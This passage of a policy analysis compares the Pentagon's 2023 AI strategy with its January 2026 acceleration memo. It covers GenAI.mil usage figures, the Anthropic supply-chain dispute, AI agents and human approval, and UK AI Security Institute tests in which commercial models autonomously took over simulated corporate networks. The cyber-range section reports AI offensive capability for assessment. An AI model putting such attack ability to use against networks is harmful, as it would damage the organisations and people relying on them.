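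Adoption was slow even after officials had chosen the products. In January 2026, Hegseth promised that xAI's model, Grok, would join GenAI.mil that month. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join too. The department added both on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and three years and nine months after ChatGPT's public release. Vincent (2026) calls the integration "long-anticipated" in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

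Use of the platform grew quickly, though the published figures don't all count the same thing. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that all but one of the military services had made it their preferred AI platform within about two months. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of users at 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By September, more than two million people were using it in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

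| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Over 800,000 | Unique users since launch | GovCIO Media & Research |
| Early February | Over 1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| Late May | 1.3 million | Users, with no period given | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 31 August | 1.7 million | Users, with no period given | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
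| September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael's claim of daily use is doubtful. By late May, users had entered 57 million prompts, or about 350,000 a day since the launch. Just one prompt a day from each of 1.5 million people in June would have been more than four times that average. Use was probably rising, but it's more likely that Michael was using "every day" loosely.

Even the September figure shows only that people used the platform. Hegseth had ordered every member of the department to start using AI "immediately," so some may have used it only because they were told to. Under his January strategy, future funding for AI efforts also depends mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, so an office that wants to keep its tools has a reason to raise its usage whether or not the tools help.

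To show the platform's value, the department would have to compare similar staff with and without it, counting their errors and the time they spend checking the model's work. Officials have mostly offered examples instead. Michael described a report to Congress that would normally take 200 hours of staff time and took five with AI. He didn't say whether the five hours included checking the facts. If checking took another 60 hours, for example, the saving would be 135 hours rather than the 195 he implied.

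Working with suppliers proved harder than the strategy suggested. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in January 2026 Hegseth criticized models that "won't allow you to fight wars," and that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk." Anthropic sued, and in late August a judge ruled the designation unlawful.

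The 2023 strategy's advice on buying covers dependence on one vendor, data rights and intellectual property, but not suppliers that limit how the armed forces may use a product. Such limits are more likely with general models. A company that sells a truck-parts forecaster has little reason to ban its use in weapons, but a general model that forecasts parts can also help choose targets. The January 2026 strategy addresses this by requiring contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use."

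The department also couldn't simply buy the computing power that industry sells. Michael argued that secret and top secret work needs its own cloud, cut off from other systems. The department requested close to $30 billion for fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure. The strategy had correctly predicted that demand for computing power would grow rapidly, but it didn't estimate the cost.

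### AI agents and human decisions

The department's January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy is a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior leaders. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects," each with one leader and monthly progress reports. Two are about AI agents. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Enterprise Agents covers office work.

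| Subject | 2023 strategy | January 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The base of the pyramid | No pyramid; data is one of five "enablers," with infrastructure, models, policies and talent |
| New commercial models | No deadline | Deploy the latest within 30 days of public release |
| Progress reports | Yearly | Monthly |
| AI agents | No mention | Two of seven projects |
| Speed and risk | Move quickly, with testing and ethical principles | Moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" |

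The Department of War doesn't define "alignment" in the memo. Researchers usually mean how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

The 30-day rule partly fills a gap in the 2023 strategy, which gave nobody the job of watching for new frontier models. To meet the deadline, the CDAO has to know what companies are about to release. But the same deadline applies to minor updates and major advances, so the rule isn't a capability trigger. It also leaves testers little time unless companies give them early access, and the division in charge of Responsible AI had seven empty posts a month after Hegseth signed the memo.

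Officials still describe AI as support for human decisions. Michael said in June 2026 that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI." He said AI can then suggest when to strike a target that someone else has selected, based on weather and the positions of US and allied forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* likewise finds that the Pentagon's strategy documents leave decisions with military leaders and other authorized people. The January memo contains no such statement, although it has classified annexes, and a separate directive covers autonomous weapons.

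The fourth assumption survived as policy, but agents make it less clear how much the human is deciding. Suppose an agent at an Army supply command spots likely shortages, compares suppliers and drafts purchase orders, and an officer approves each one. The officer can check the agent's reasoning on ten orders a day, but 300 would leave only 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and the officer would mostly be accepting the agent's judgment. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned in Military Times against this habit of deferring to the machine.

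DefenseScoop (2026) reported that department staff had built about 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. That number doesn't show how many agents were used regularly or how much they did without approval. Training lagged behind demand. In June, Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for it, about one for every 30 users, and that there was a waiting list.

The 2023 strategy mostly sought to improve existing work. In the new memo, Hegseth went further and told the department to imagine how it would have designed its procedures if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to rebuild them that way. By the tests in the first section's table, this is some evidence that the memo leaves room for general capability. But its orders on talent are about hiring more technical staff, and it doesn't say which jobs might disappear, include a test for abilities nobody asked for, or mention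 AGI.

### Commercial models that can attack a network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured the hacking ability of new models since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly.

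The institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a program or system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The other kind uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to complete a long series of connected steps. One range, "The Last Ones," imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

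In a later round of AI Security Institute tests, a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower," a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, their success counts would differ by three or more about 37 percent of the time. The evidence that general models can finish a long attack is much stronger than the evidence that the newer version was twice as good at it.

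A small improvement per step also greatly raises the chance of finishing a job with many steps. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3 percent of steps to finish 3 attempts in 10, and at about 98.4 percent to finish 6 in 10.

The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results apply most directly to poorly protected networks. The Pentagon monitors its own networks, but those of some of its small suppliers may be more like the simulated ones. Skeptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes. That makes Anthropic's model less exceptional but is hardly reassuring, because it means at least two companies had models with this ability.

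A single commercial AI model can now give the Pentagon a better office assistant and give anyone with access to it a better means of attack. In the 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense wrote about using AI to secure its networks (page 9) and expected competitors to adopt AI and adversaries to steal American technology (page 16). It did not consider that a company's new model might require an urgent response even if the department never bought it. The omission is partly a matter of scope, but cyberattacks and adoption are connected because an office that installs such a model must also decide what the model may access.

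### What the drafters could have known

The delay in issuing guidance was the easiest failure to foresee. In March 2022, GAO had found that none of the department's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources needed, and that the department had not yet defined who was responsible for what. The CDAO's charter was more than a year overdue when reviewers cleared the strategy. The drafters therefore had good reason to doubt that further guidance would arrive quickly, and they could have put some indicators in the strategy itself.

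The strategy could also have limited its claim about data, since Martell had already told Congress that the department would have to act on dirty data. One sentence exempting uses such as drafting text and writing code would have been enough.

This kind of conflict with a supplier was foreseeable in 2023. Google had decided in 2018, after employee protests, not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Nobody could have predicted which company would be involved or that the dispute would end up in court.

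It is less clear whether the strategy should have anticipated agents. Hobbyists had built crude ones on GPT-4 by the spring of 2023, but these often got stuck or repeated themselves. A careful drafter might have mentioned agents as a possibility, but predicting that the department would have 100,000 of them within three years would have been bold.

Judging the strategy by the timing of the cyber results is mostly hindsight, because there was no public evidence in June 2023 that a general model could complete a 32-step attack by April 2026. But officials were already concerned about the possibility by the week of the strategy's launch, since Executive Order 14110 listed automated cyberattacks among the dangers of powerful models.

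In September 2024, Useful Fiction (2024) imagined a GAO report from August 2028 on how the strategy had failed. In the story, slow adoption of data tools and AI leads to failed programs and lost battles. Nearly a year after the launch, adopting useful technology too slowly was still the obvious way to imagine the strategy failing. In January 2026, Jake Glassman, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that even six months earlier he "would never have thought we'd be where we are today." He was promoting the department's progress at a conference, so the remark is only mild evidence that insiders were still being surprised.

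### New leaders and new priorities

Better models are only one reason the 2026 strategy differs from the 2023 one. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made American "dominance" in AI official policy. The CDAO also lost its separate place near the top of the department in August 2025, when it was moved under the undersecretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. Hicks had raised the priority of the office's work when she created it in 2021, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* explains.

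Some of the January 2026 orders come from politics and would make as much sense if the models were weaker. The clearest examples are the ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'" and the rejection of calls to slow AI development. In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer called such a slowdown "unilateral disarmament," according to Graham. People who agreed with him about what the models could do might still favor one.

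Other parts continue the 2023 strategy under new names. Hegseth wanted user feedback "within days not years," systems with replaceable parts, and data catalogs. A companion memo called for a War Data Platform to give standardized, secure access to trusted data, according to AFACPO (2026). The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises "decision superiority," which is close to the "decision advantage" of 2023.

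Progress in AI had more to do with the orders on agents and the 30-day deadline. Hegseth justified the deadline by the "unprecedented velocity" of frontier models, and an order to field agents would have made little sense in 2023, when they rarely worked. The Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024, issued before the change of government, had already steered the Pentagon toward general-purpose systems and regular talks with industry. Two administrations with very different politics moved away from the 2023 approach in the same direction, which suggests that the technology was a large part of the reason. Only the Trump administration, however, set faster deadlines and accepted more risk.
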